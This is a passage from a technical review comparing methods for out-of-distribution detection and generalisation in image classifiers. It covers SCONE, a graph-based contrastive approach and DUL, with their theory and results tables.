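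An earlier method, WOODS, trains the detector to reject as many wild pictures as possible while rejecting at most 5% of the labelled training images and keeping the classifier accurate on them. This works when all the unfamiliar wild pictures belong to new classes. If the wild pictures also include noisy pictures of cats, the detector learns to reject those too, and the classifier's predictions for them become uncertain.

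SCONE adds a negative margin η. Labelled images must now have an energy below η, while the detector still rejects only inputs with an energy above zero. Noisy cats close to ordinary cats in the embedding should then also have an energy below zero.

Bai and colleagues prove this for two classes under strong assumptions. Let g be the gap between the two logits, which they fix at g/2 and −g/2. If every labelled image is classified correctly with an energy below η, its gap in favour of the correct class is more than −2η − 2 log 2. For η = −10, that is 18.6. Now suppose that each noisy image lies within distance δ of a labelled image of the same class, and that the gap changes by at most L per unit of distance. If Lδ = 6, the noisy image still has a gap of at least 12.6 in favour of the right class. The general condition is

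η < −log 2 − Lδ/2

The table shows what happened in practice, with house numbers as the OOD images. A margin of zero corresponds to WOODS.

| Margin η | Accuracy on noisy images | House numbers wrongly accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 52.8% | 2.1% |
| −2 | 58.5% | 3.2% |
| −10 | 84.7% | 10.9% |
| −50 | 84.6% | 19.2% |

Accuracy on ordinary images stayed close to 95% throughout. The margin greatly improved accuracy on noisy images but made detection somewhat worse, and moving it beyond −10 only weakened detection further. An ordinary network with a Mahalanobis score did somewhat worse than SCONE on both measures, classifying 75.1% of noisy images correctly and wrongly accepting 12.9% of house numbers. But when the OOD images were textures, SCONE wrongly accepted 37.2% of them, compared with 15.0% for the Mahalanobis score, even though SCONE had seen textures during training.

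Bai and colleagues choose the margin without labels, by looking for a sudden drop in the share of wild images that the detector rejects. This share fell from 55.5% at a margin of −2 to 17.3% at −10. Noisy and OOD images together made up 60% of the mixture, so at −2 the detector was evidently rejecting most of the noisy ones.

SCONE's main limitation is that it needs wild data resembling what arrives later. In these experiments, the wild data had the same type of noise as the test data, and the OOD images in both came from the same dataset. With no noisy images in the wild mixture, accuracy on noisy test images was 76.5%, barely above ordinary training. It rose to 78.3% when noisy images made up 10% of the mixture, and to 86.2% at 90%. A new kind of corruption, or an animal absent from the wild data, would be a harder test.

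The results also depend on the type of change. With frosted-glass blur, the margin raised accuracy from 38.2% to 69.3%, but with changed brightness, accuracy was about 95% with or without the margin. On PACS, where the test pictures come in a style absent from the labelled data, SCONE averaged 86.4% and ordinary training 85.7%. Group DRO scored 84.1% there, so a method that works well for rare subgroups does not necessarily help with new styles.

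### A graph of similar pictures

Wang and Li (2024), in *Bridging OOD Detection and Generalization*, use the same kind of mixture but train with a contrastive loss, so their method is the closest of these to SupCon. They describe the training data as a graph whose points are altered views of pictures. Two views are strongly linked if they could come from the same picture, or if they come from labelled pictures of the same class. Minimising the loss is equivalent to finding the main directions of variation in this graph, so they can work out the embedding exactly in simple cases.

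Their example has labelled sketches of angels and tigers, unlabelled paintings of angels and tigers, and pandas as the new class. Let α be the strength of the link between pictures of the same class in different styles, and β the strength between different classes in the same style. With the weights that they assume, there are two outcomes:

- If (9/8)α > β, the embedding separates angels from tigers, and a classifier trained on the sketches labels every painting correctly.
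- If (9/8)α < β, painted angels and painted tigers get the same embedding, so no classifier can tell them apart.

The pandas remain well separated from the sketches in both cases, so good detection is not evidence of good generalisation, even when both result from training with the same loss.

The experiments used the distance to the nearest neighbours as the detection score. With house numbers as OOD, accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images was 86.6%, and the detector wrongly accepted only 0.13% of the house numbers. With textures as OOD, it wrongly accepted 12.1%, far fewer than SCONE, but accuracy on noisy images was 81.4%, about four points below SCONE's. Accuracy on ordinary images was also one to two points lower. As before, the main tests used added noise, and the wild data contained the kinds of image used in the test. Wang and Li also tested the method on Office-Home, which contains images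 of everyday objects in several visual styles.

### Does better detection have to cost accuracy?

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, argue that many detectors owe their good results to a hidden loss of accuracy on altered images. Training on outliers makes a network uncertain about unfamiliar pictures, and noisy pictures of known classes are somewhat unfamiliar too. They prove a lower limit on the classification loss for altered images:

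loss ≥ C − √2 · √(D − log K) − 2d

D is the detection loss, which reaches its minimum, log K, when the network gives all K classes equal probability on OOD images. The term d measures how differently networks can behave on altered images and on OOD images, and C is a constant. Better detection training brings D closer to log K, which raises the limit. If d is large, the limit may be too low to matter.

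The theorem is about the cross-entropy loss, which can rise when a network becomes less confident but still predicts the right label. It applies to detectors that use the output probabilities, not to distance scores. Adding a distance score to a trained network doesn't change the labels it predicts, so it can't lower accuracy.

The experiments do show a loss of accuracy, but the training method affects how much weight the detection term can have before accuracy drops. With outlier exposure, even the smallest weight tested raised the error on noisy CIFAR-10 images from 9.55% to 13.58%, while cutting FPR95 from 35.15% to 8.36%. A network trained to give outliers high energy lost little accuracy until the weight was larger, as the next table shows.

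| Weight of the detection term | Error on noisy CIFAR-10 images | FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.55% | 20.57% |
| 0.0001 | 9.46% | 14.69% |
| 0.001 | 10.32% | 13.54% |
| 0.01 | 16.43% | 8.15% |
| 0.1 | 24.38% | 6.11% |

The first third of the reduction in FPR95 came with almost no loss of accuracy, but the last two points came with an eight-point drop. With this kind of training, an engineer could stop well before that drop.

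Zhang and colleagues try to avoid the trade-off with a method called DUL, in which the network predicts a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible class probabilities with one positive parameter per class. For two classes, the parameters (90, 10) and (9, 1) both give 90% for the first class, but the second pair represents much less certainty. DUL trains the network to lower this certainty on outliers while keeping the predicted class probabilities the same. The detector uses the certainty and the classifier uses the probabilities, so one network can give different outputs for the two tasks.

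The table compares methods on CIFAR-10. The outliers used in training came from different classes than the OOD test images.

| Method | Accuracy on noisy images | FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training, softmax confidence | 87.4% | 42.0% |
| Ordinary training, Mahalanobis | 87.4% | 32.5% |
| Outlier exposure | 80.5% | 11.6% |
| SCONE | 84.7% | 8.0% |
| DUL | 87.9% | 6.9% |

DUL kept the accuracy of ordinary training and detected out-of-distribution inputs best in this comparison. SCONE was less accurate than ordinary training on noisy images, and its accuracy dropped to 78.8% with another set of outliers. This supports the suspicion that its earlier success depended on wild data that closely matched the test data. On 200 ImageNet classes, DUL improved detection by less, with an FPR95 of 49.1% compared with 58.2% for ordinary training with softmax confidence.

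### Noise, new styles and rare subgroups

The main results for the joint methods so far are on corruptions, with some tests on new visual styles. Neither is a good substitute for testing on rare subgroups. The added noise affects every class and subgroup in the same way, and a noisy image of a cat usually still resembles the clean cats in the training set, but an otterhound may look more like a shaggy grey cat than like most other dogs. SCONE's proof requires each shifted image to lie close to a labelled image of the same class, which is much less certain when the training set has only fifty otterhounds.

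SCONE could even make things worse in the invented district. It trains the detector to reject as many of the district's pictures as it can while rejecting at most 5% of the training pictures. Otterhounds make up a fifth of the district's pictures but only 0.5% of the training pictures, so rejecting all of them would use only a tenth of that 5% limit. If the embedding keeps otterhounds apart from other dogs, this would be an efficient way to satisfy the training objective. The reported tests on noise and new styles would not reveal this failure, but a separate false-alarm rate for each subgroup would.
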